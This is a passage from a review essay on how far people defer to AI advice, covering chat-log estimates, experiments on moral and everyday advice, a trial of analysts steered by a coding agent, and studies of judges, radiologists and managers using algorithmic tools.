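The cases could instead be concentrated among a few people. The average would still be 0.36 severe conversations per user per year, so if each affected user had *k* of them a year, the share of users affected would be 0.36/*k*.

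| Severe conversations per affected user in a year | Share of users affected |
|---|---|
| Usually 1 (spread evenly) | 30% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 52 | 0.7% |
| 360 (every conversation) | 0.1% |

Eisikovits and Feldman argue that people need regular practice to keep their judgment. One severe conversation a year would hardly interrupt that practice, so the scenario in which 30% of users have one should worry them least, even though it involves the most people. The 0.7% who had one every week would be in much more danger. At this rate, no more than 3% of users could average one or more severe conversations a month, however the conversations were distributed.

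The cases are probably concentrated among certain users. Anthropic says they most often involve people who actively and repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on emotionally charged decisions. But Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could see someone ask for instructions a hundred times in one conversation but not whether that person returned the next day. Counting conversations also doesn't measure how much a person hands over in each one. The users who had Claude write every line of a courtship may have handed over dozens of small decisions in a single chat.

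The same method gives higher limits if moderate cases also count. The average user would have about 1.9 conversations a year with at least moderate potential for distorted value judgments, so at most 16% of users could have one every month, and at most 4% could have one every week.

The 6% of conversations in which people ask for personal guidance is a rough upper limit on ordinary deference. At 360 conversations a year, the average user would ask Claude for such guidance about 21 times, or once every two and a half weeks. Even if she deferred every time, she would make most of her everyday decisions herself, including how to speak to her children and whether to help a neighbor. But those 21 conversations might include whether to change careers or leave her husband, and people get few chances to practice such decisions.

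## Experiments on following AI advice in moral and everyday questions

Experiments can show how a chatbot's answer affects a person's judgment, which chat logs seldom do. bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement* describes an early experiment from 2023, with 767 participants, in which Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had people read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save others. People's own answers tended to agree with the advice they had read. Most people never face such a choice, so later researchers have tested more ordinary dilemmas, and some have also studied why people follow the advice.

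### Everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three online experiments in the UK on conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a stranger online who would pay $300.

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but Landes and colleagues told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher with a PhD. Participants then marked what the person in each dilemma should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Believing that the advice came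 from a philosopher rather than an AI made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 points against 51).

This study had too few participants to establish that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Based on a calculation from the published statistics, one could have been around 10 points more persuasive than the other, which is nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. But in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a University of Regensburg doctoral dissertation, Wolff (2026) found no meaningful difference between human and AI advisers in any of four studies, which covered everyday and life-and-death dilemmas. In one of them, people saw advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two disagreed, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and the source mattered little.

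Landes and colleagues' second experiment tested whether an AI's record mattered. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, supposedly to help improve it. For half of them, it gave sensible answers. For the rest, it gave useless ones. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Then everyone saw the original dilemma again, with the same well-written advice as in the first experiment, and answered a second time. The researchers' statistical model implies that their answers moved on average as follows:

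| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |
| Useless | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more selfish |

Before seeing the advice on the dilemma, participants rated the sensible version at 38 and the useless one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, but they followed both about equally. The size of these shifts is probably not typical, because Landes and colleagues chose two dilemmas on which the advice had worked well in the first experiment.

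One explanation is that people were responding to good reasons, which are just as good when they come from an unreliable source. The third experiment tested this with 663 people. AdviceAI was always sensible beforehand and always recommended the selfish option, but the text after the recommendation varied. One group got the same good reasons as before, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education or better equipment. Another got a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made the advice as long as the other versions. The last group got absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

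The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase this effect. Adding absurd reasons instead moved people about 7 points toward the altruistic option, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it.

### Why this looks like deference

If the reasons had convinced people, removing them should have stopped people from changing their answers. The restatement gave participants no new information except that the AI favored selling to the stranger, and that seems to have been enough to change some answers. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each piece of advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks wrong. This would also explain why AdviceAI's earlier nonsense had so little effect, since people were judging each piece of advice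 rather than the adviser.

The experiment is better evidence that advice changes people's answers even when it comes without reasons than that reasons add nothing. If the groups were about the same size, advice with good reasons shifted answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the recommendation alone. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 4 points on that difference, so good reasons could have added nothing or doubled the effect of the advice.

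Their answers also did not move far. Across the groups given good reasons and no reasons, the average answer went from 25 points on the altruistic side to 17, so people still leaned toward keeping the promise to the uncle. Landes and colleagues define deference as giving an adviser's word considerable weight, even alongside other reasons. On the stricter definition, in which the adviser's judgment replaces one's own reasons, a small shift would not count, though the average could still include a few people who deferred completely.

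Some participants may have changed their answers without deferring, even in the looser sense. The recommendation could have anchored their answers. People who already wanted the extra $100 and felt guilty about it might also have taken the recommendation as permission, although that would not explain why altruistic advice changed answers too. A group that answered twice without advice would have shown how much people change their answers anyway.

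Nobody knows how bad advice has to be before people reject it. Chatbots are unlikely to tell users about sentient laptops. A more realistic danger is advice that sounds reasonable but leaves out something important, such as how the uncle would feel if he found out. Landes and colleagues did not test this kind of advice.

### Do reasons matter after all?

In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) report an experiment with 1,269 participants, separate from their 2023 one. Participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. The result was the same when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser.

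Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found the opposite. They work at a neuroscience laboratory run by the Russian bank Sberbank, and they adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people heard a group agree on an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. Their 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing one person to save several. Before answering 12 of these, three of the four groups heard others choose an option that most people would find morally unacceptable. One group heard six actors on a video call. The other two heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, which gave one group only its answers and gave the other a sentence or two of philosophical justification as well. The control group heard no one else's answers.

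The AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the six people, and significantly more than the AI that gave only answers. But it is hard to tell how much influence that was. Venerina and colleagues scored how far each person's answers were from a baseline from the control group, and they interpret a low score as conformity. A low score would seem to show that the person resisted the influence, so either their description of the score or their interpretation of it is wrong. They also don't compare the AI that gave only answers with the control group, so it may have had no effect.

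The study's clearest finding is that participants agreed more sincerely with the AI that gave reasons than with the actors. Participants answered each question aloud and also on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people often agreed in public and disagreed in private. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed. People had little reason to pretend to agree with a machine, and one participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?"

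The AI in this experiment repeatedly made shocking choices. Without reasons, it may have seemed broken, and some participants who heard only its answers said afterward that it was not fully trained. Landes and colleagues think people defer only when nothing looks wrong. If so, people would accept a recommendation to sell a laptop to the highest bidder without hearing reasons, but they might not accept a recommendation to kill someone. Giving reasons could make the second recommendation look acceptable. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Krügel and colleagues also used a life-and-death dilemma and found no effect of reasons. But they used only one dilemma, so their participants did not hear the AI make a series of repugnant choices.

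In Moscow, the AI messages that gave reasons were also longer and more learned than those that didn't, with references to ideas like the principle of double effect, which concerns harm that someone foresees but does not intend. Landes and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping all their advice the same length. One Moscow participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, because "the fundamental postulates are built into him". Someone who thinks this way could take the philosophy as a sign of expertise and defer to the AI. So even where reasons increase an AI's influence, people may not be weighing them. An experiment could test this by giving some people learned-sounding reasons that don't support the recommendation.

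Wolff's dissertation suggests that people respond to the content of advice. In dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to follow moral rules such as the one against killing reliably affected people's choices, but advice to save the most lives had little effect. People who deferred to an adviser regardless of what it recommended would have followed both. In another of Wolff's studies, participants who received advice after making a decision were much less likely to stick to it when the advice opposed it, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds. Wolff thinks people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort. This is consistent with their following some advice and not other advice, if they take the shortcut only when they find the recommendation acceptable.

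For everyday questions, the larger experiments by Landes and by Krügel and their colleagues are better evidence than the Moscow experiment. The larger experiments suggest that adding reasons to a chatbot's advice would not be enough to make users think harder.

### Advice about people's own lives

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice that people could act on in their own lives, where they had something to lose. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, and most of the participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their own health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

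In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, so a good part of the 75.6% may reflect how readily people say yes to such a question. Participants may also have misremembered what they did, or counted things they would have done anyway. But they were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they were not only confirming existing plans.

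Luettgau and colleagues judged the stakes of advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the recommended action was. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. Among people with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%. The researchers conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to what is at stake. This seems to count against Yang's expectation that high stakes keep people thinking for themselves.

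The study does not quite test Yang's claim, though, because a person can think hard about advice and then follow it. The advice was also mostly sound. GPT-4o produced potentially harmful advice in about 0.09% of its messages, and the researchers' filter blocked those before anyone saw them. If high-stakes advice was as good as the rest, following it as often as the rest would not have been a mistake. How much people questioned the AI is a better sign of whether they deferred to it. People who asked more questions and raised more objections were about as likely to follow the advice as others. At least some of those who followed it had therefore argued with the AI first, and they may have been heeding the advice rather than deferring to it.

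Younger participants, whose judgment still has the most to gain from practice, were more likely to say that they had followed the advice. Giving the AI access to personal information, such as participants' answers to questions about their problem, slightly raised the proportion who said they had followed it, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots, which may remember hundreds of a user's conversations.

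### Puzzles and facts

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for overreliance with puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each of seven puzzles, while another 121 worked alone. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

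The 80% figure applies only when people chose to consult the chatbot, which they did on about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles. Many of them would have made the same mistake without help, since people working alone got only 46% of the puzzles right. Access to the chatbot lowered that score to 31.5% when it was wrong and raised it to 71% when it was right. The drop of about 14 percentage points is evidence of overreliance, but on a smaller scale than the 80% figure suggests.

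Shaw and Nave could not observe participants' thinking, so they infer from participants' behavior that people gave the chatbot's answers little scrutiny. Some may have read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, as people often find the intuitive answer convincing on their own. Trusting a chatbot with such puzzles is also reasonable if it usually gets them right, and participants could not have known that the researchers had told this one to give wrong answers. The more worrying result is that people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as it gave them more wrong answers.

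In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they received both the money and the feedback, so either could have been responsible. If it was mainly the feedback, the improvement would be hard to reproduce in moral decisions, where people seldom get any.

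Before judging a question, people have to decide whether they know enough to judge it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this decision in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose ones that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and in some conditions they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people declined.

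| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People unsurprisingly stop saying "I don't know" once they have an answer from a source they trust. They would probably do the same if a friend who loved films told them the color of the uniform. But some people with AI must also have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for a wrong one. With no money at stake, people with AI gave the correct answer only 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it, even though they answered more questions. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it, also with no money at stake.

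When money was at stake in the third experiment, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got 16% right instead of 11%. The published averages imply that people with AI still lost about 36 cents each over the six questions. People without it lost about 3 cents, mostly because they declined to answer so often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can use their own judgment but become less willing to. People relied on the AI less when they had something to lose, which somewhat supports Yang's view. The stakes were tiny, and larger ones might have a greater effect.

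Both sets of experiments used AI that was wrong far more often than people would expect. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on several stronger models, which were frequently right on all but the hardest question. The results show what happens when an AI fails, not how often people defer to good advice, and failures become rarer as models improve.

No one has tested whether people also become less willing to say "I don't know" about moral questions. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why the effect should be limited to films. If it extends to moral questions, it would affect an important part of practical wisdom, since a wise person often has to recognize that she doesn't yet understand a situation. The accountant might need to find out whether her colleague's trips were really fictitious before she decides anything, and a chatbot that immediately tells her what to do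 could make her feel she already knows enough. But people may hold on to their moral views more firmly than to their memory of a film, and the participants in Landes and colleagues' study mostly kept their moral views.

### What people say and what they do

People say they do not want machines to make moral decisions. Landes and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including one by Bigman and Gray from 2018, and others in which people trusted a human moral adviser more than an AI that gave identical advice. Some participants in Moscow felt the same way, and one called the AI a "soulless machine".

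This reluctance is stronger when the AI would act for people than when it would only advise them. Park and colleagues asked 121 people in the US and UK which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for various tasks. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, but in 38% when it would act on their behalf. They were still willing to let an AI act for them in the other 62%, although these choices were hypothetical.

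People also seemed to want an adviser that reasoned as they did. When choosing which one to ask about a dilemma, they most often (40% of the time) picked the one that appealed to the values they cared about most but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favor. They picked it more often than the adviser that shared both their values and their conclusion. This is encouraging, because someone who only wanted her decision confirmed would not choose that way. Yet in Landes and colleagues' third experiment, good reasons and bare recommendations did not differ significantly in how far they moved people's answers, even though people said the reasons had made them rethink more.

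Participants in that experiment also mostly said that the AI had not affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. Similarly, 80% of participants in a 2023 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl said the advice had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. That figure does not prove that they were wrong, since the advice could have changed only the other 20%'s answers. The experiment with the useless AdviceAI is better evidence of a gap between attitudes and behavior, because people said they were less willing to follow its advice even though it had just influenced them as much as the sensible version did. Lin et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, note that research reviews warn against using people's stated trust in AI to judge whether it changes their decisions.

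What people say about moral advice from AI may still predict whether they ask for it, since someone who dislikes the idea may never ask a chatbot. Most of these experiments on moral questions could not test that, because the researchers gave the advice unasked. Landes and colleagues expect that AI moral advisers may struggle to attract users, which would fit with the small number of conversations in which people hand over value judgments to Claude.

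Reluctance to ask AI for advice protects people less when the advice appears without their asking. In the last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, and people were about as unwilling to say "I don't know" as when they had to request the answer. Search engines already put AI-written summaries above their results, so someone who would never ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague may still read AI advice about it while looking up the law.

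## Deference by professionals and institutions

Employers often choose the AI that their staff use, so a professional may get its advice without asking for it. Her training and her concern for her reputation might make her hard to sway. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested that assumption in their trial with 50 analysts, in which a coin toss decided what the agent would recommend.

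### The analysts' trial

The analysts worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional cooperative that subsidized a voluntary advisory service for its member farms. They spent about an hour analyzing the cooperative's data with Claude Code, then estimated how much the service raised productivity and recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted to see a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

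The work involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per dollar of operating costs | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only farms enrolled in the service |
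| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Some of these choices look technical but involve values. Weighting farms by production makes a large farm count for more than a small one, so the analyst has to consider whom the cooperative should benefit. That judgment is close to what practical wisdom requires, although nobody in the trial faced a moral dilemma as stark as the accountant's.

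Analysts chose the side selected by the coin flip in 86% of the first four decisions. By the earlier calculation, this means the agent's recommendation determined about 72% of those decisions. This matches the trial's main estimate that analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent recommended it than when it recommended the other one.

Some of this influence was probably persuasion, and the analysts' behavior during the task gives a rough idea of how much. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. These decisions look most like deference, though an analyst could have considered the agent's argument and silently agreed. When analysts had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and about 7% of the time if it agreed. Those who switched after the agent disagreed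 may well have been convinced by its argument. There cannot have been many of these switches, because the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend what it favored, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the sides the coin had assigned, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore think hard about whether to extend the service and still reach a conclusion that the agent's earlier advice had largely determined.

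None of the analysts suspected that someone had told the agent which side to take. Most accurately remembered what they had decided, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far the agent swayed people. However, a trial with 50 participants could easily miss a moderate difference.

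The trial had other limitations. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The trial used only one task, with made-up data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had no more than two years of experience in analysis. An agricultural economist who had studied cooperatives for twenty years might have been much harder to persuade. Herdagdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard, though flexibility in the analysis is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points.

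Ordinary agents, which have no hidden instructions, still tend toward particular answers. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts working alone would split evenly on a question, and an agent swayed 72% of them toward its usual answer, 86 out of 100 would give that answer. Several teams using the same agent might then seem to confirm one another's findings when they had all taken the same advice. An agent not told to take a side might argue less firmly, which would make the effect smaller.

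Even knowing all this, an employer might still want its analysts to use the agent. According to 凤凰网, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. These flaws can be checked for, but analysts using the agent also made fewer of their own judgments on questions that can't be checked.

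The trial also cannot show how many professionals work this way. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that only 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 used a coding agent more than once a week. The survey recruited people for a study that offered free access to Claude, so it probably overstated use at the time, though use may well have grown since. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents that often, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. If agents do take over judgment calls, they will do so first for the researchers with the least practice at making them.

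### Judges who overrule risk scores

Judges have long worked with algorithmic advice, and they often reject it. Most of the research on them covers the years before 2025 and tools much simpler than an AI agent. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, based on their record and circumstances, but it doesn't provide counterarguments when the judge disagrees.

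New York City's pretrial assessment recommended release without bail for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges followed this recommendation about half the time when the charge was nonviolent and less than a third of the time when it was violent. They would have released some of these people without the recommendation, so these rates are upper limits on how often they deferred.

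*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, the Data Collaborative for Justice study behind those figures, found that judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the person had earlier warrants or convictions or lacked a stable home. The assessment already included these facts, so the judges were in effect counting them twice. The researchers linked this habit to racial differences in who had to post bail or stay in jail. Judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn followed release recommendations most often, and judges on Staten Island did so least often.

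Individual judges also differ in how often they follow risk assessments. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped predict which group they were in.

Overruling an algorithm does not necessarily show good judgment. In older research summarized in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, bail judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. They could not easily justify this by citing other considerations, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.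 The judges still practiced making decisions, but they got poor feedback, since nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. On the skill view of practical wisdom, we would expect such practice to teach little.

Judges in Pennsylvania, where Forer once sat, have had a risk score for sentencing since 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. The study argued that this was a form of professional resistance, and that individual judges' distrust of the tool or anxiety about automation could not explain it. Unlike Forer, these judges could keep their discretion by not reading the report.

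### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Doctors are harder to classify than judges, because the same doctors may doubt an AI system on one kind of case and rely on it too much on another. The largest field study here, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), followed 389 radiologists reading 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital system, which introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022. The data end in August 2024, so the software studied is now a few years old. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Otherwise it showed a gray marker and left the scan where it was.

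Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans where it reported a clot and 97% of those where it reported none. The 97% is weak evidence of deference because most of the scans probably contained no clot, and a radiologist who never looked at the AI's result would also agree with it on most of them. The change over time is more informative. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in its first year of use and 12% by the second, after which the rate leveled off.

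Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or may have gradually stopped questioning it. Their judgment would be safe in the first case but not in the second, and the override rate would be the same in both. The hospital system also received improved versions of the interface during these years, which could have helped.

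Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to reject one, and experience had no clear relationship with agreement. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time, compared with 81% both for those who hovered over 8% and for those who hovered over 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the AI and the 45% group was checking it carefully, so the same override rate can result from ignoring advice or from considering it.

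Doctors who screen for breast cancer also seem to distrust the AI's alarms. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial with 54,991 women in which a panel discussed every mammogram that a radiologist or the software had flagged. The panel called back 14.2% of the women when a radiologist had flagged the mammogram, 4.6% when the software had, and 57.2% when two radiologists had.

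Doctors seem less cautious when the AI finds nothing. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 32% higher without AI than with it. In an older study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, described by The Transmitter, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. Six people is a very small sample, but neither this result nor the trial with analysts suggests that expertise protects people.

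A doctor can inspect an alarm from the software and reject it, but when the software reports nothing, she has to keep searching on her own initiative, and the lack of an alarm may be enough to make her stop. This second influence is more worrying for practical wisdom, because noticing what matters in a particular case comes before weighing advice.

### Why deference varies at work

Yang expects people to stay engaged because they must answer for their decisions. The radiologists all signed their own reports in the same hospital system, yet some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. Their formal responsibility was presumably much the same, so it cannot explain the difference.

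The order in which people and AI give their views seems to matter. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's position shifted the outcome by 53 percentage points, compared with 72 across all decisions. Taking a side first may therefore reduce an AI's influence but leave much of it in place. The comparison is rough because the analysts who spoke first may also have known more. In the hospital system, the AI always went first on scans with a suspected clot, since its alert moved them to the top of the queue. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal to fix the order in advance, with either the AI or the doctor completing one part of the work before the other begins.

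How visible the choice is may explain more of the gap between judges and analysts. A New York judge receives an explicit recommendation and knows that releasing the defendant is her decision. An analyst may not notice that weighting farms by production is a decision if it comes up as one step in a program the agent is writing. Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code found that users decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. The trial suggests that much of an expert's judgment goes into how the work is done.

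People also find it easier to reject advice that they can check. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that doctors override about half of the warnings from older, rule-based software, such as alerts about drug interactions. A doctor can compare such a warning with what she knows about the patient, but she cannot follow the calculations of a neural network. Explanations of the network's output have mixed effects. In an experiment reported by Euronews (2024), highlighting the relevant part of a chest X-ray made doctors faster and more accurate when the AI was right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment in which researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations on mammograms. The six radiologists often followed the altered advice, and according to the article, heat maps can make an error more persuasive.

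Fear of blame could lead professionals either to follow AI recommendations or to reject them. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but no one can identify a detained person who would have returned to court without trouble. This would explain why New York judges reject so many recommendations to release. It would not explain why the bail judges in the NBER research rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, which put them at greater personal risk. A radiologist has a reason to defer, because if she dismisses an alert and the patient turns out to have a clot, the record will show that the software found it. None of these studies measured how much professionals worry about blame, so this explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

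The evidence that time pressure increases deference is also weak. In the hospital system, the average radiologist's monthly number of these scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4 while rejections of the AI's findings fell. But ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's work, and the new software could have caused both trends.

### Decisions that staff no longer make

A radiologist who accepts every AI alert still looks at the scan and could reject the next one, but if AI replaces the radiologist, nobody on the staff looks and there is no override rate to measure. Medicine has moved less far toward replacement than many people expected. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, US regulators have cleared over 700 AI models for radiology, but only a few products, such as IDx-DR, may operate without a physician reading the image. American training programs in diagnostic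 radiology offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, so new radiologists still had the chance to learn. The proposal that RSNA describes would go further and leave some cases entirely to AI.

Current evidence is much less direct for hiring, lending and benefits, the decisions that Eisikovits and Feldman worry about most. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing jobs around it. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that Adobe, Salesforce and other early users have moved toward fewer and more narrowly targeted agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software development accounts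 for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's public programming interface. These reports suggest that agents had not yet taken over most office work, but none of them counts the applicants, borrowers or claimants whose cases no employee judges. Older automated systems could also be making such decisions without appearing in any study of AI agents.

Such a count would be difficult even with full access to a company's records. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, software selects ten, and a manager interviews those ten and hires one. The software rejected 290 of the 299 unsuccessful applicants, yet the company could truthfully say that a person made the hiring decision. The manager never had to judge whether an odd career history was a warning or a strength. She has not deferred to anyone, and if a survey asked how often she follows AI advice, she might answer "never".

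The opposite problem arises when an official signs every decision the software makes but changes none, like the civil servant whom Danaher calls a rubber stamp. On paper, a human decided each case. To tell whether the official was still exercising judgment, researchers would need to know how often she overrode the software, how long she spent on each case, and whether she had information the software lacked.

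Reduced hiring may matter more for practical wisdom than layoffs do, because it could lead to the no-skilling that Ess describes even if the remaining staff never deferred to AI. But the interviews do not establish that companies cut the junior jobs in which people learn to judge, and a graduate turned away by one company may learn as much in another job.

### How managers learn to judge

Managers are a useful test of the argument because their work consists largely of particular decisions about people, and they learn it mostly by doing it. Lindebaum, Balasubramanian, Ashraf and Haack argue in a 2026 *Academy of Management Review* paper that generative AI can interfere with this learning. They use the term "managerial phronesis" for the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with other people, as the University of Bath explains.

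Lindebaum and colleagues think the danger is greatest when a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. Suppose two members of a team have fallen out. A manager with a free afternoon might talk to each of them and find out that they are quarrelling over who got credit for a project. If she has only ten minutes, she might describe the quarrel to a chatbot and send the email it drafts. The email could be sensible, but she would not have learned what was wrong or become better at finding out. Lindebaum and colleagues call the gradual result "epistemic de-skilling".

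They also describe the reverse, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to question their assumptions and consider other possibilities. They argue that AI often cannot explain its answers well, so a manager who has to justify her decision must fill the gaps herself. They therefore expect up-skilling mainly in workplaces that hold managers accountable. Their view is a more cautious version of Yang's, because they say employers have to create accountability and admit that the process takes persistent effort.

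The paper proposes a theoretical model of how managers gain or lose practical wisdom but reports no measurements of either, so it cannot show how common de-skilling is or whether accountability prevents it. A study could follow new managers for several years, some with AI and some without, and compare how well they handled situations new to both groups.

Most of the analysts in the trial justified their choices with the agent's own arguments, which raises doubt about the more hopeful half of the model. They may not have known in advance that they would have to explain themselves, and a manager who expects questions from her boss might prepare more carefully. But current AI systems produce fluent reasons for almost anything they recommend, and a manager who can repeat those reasons convincingly may never notice a gap she needs to fill.

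## Whether deferring weakens judgment, and how much would be too much

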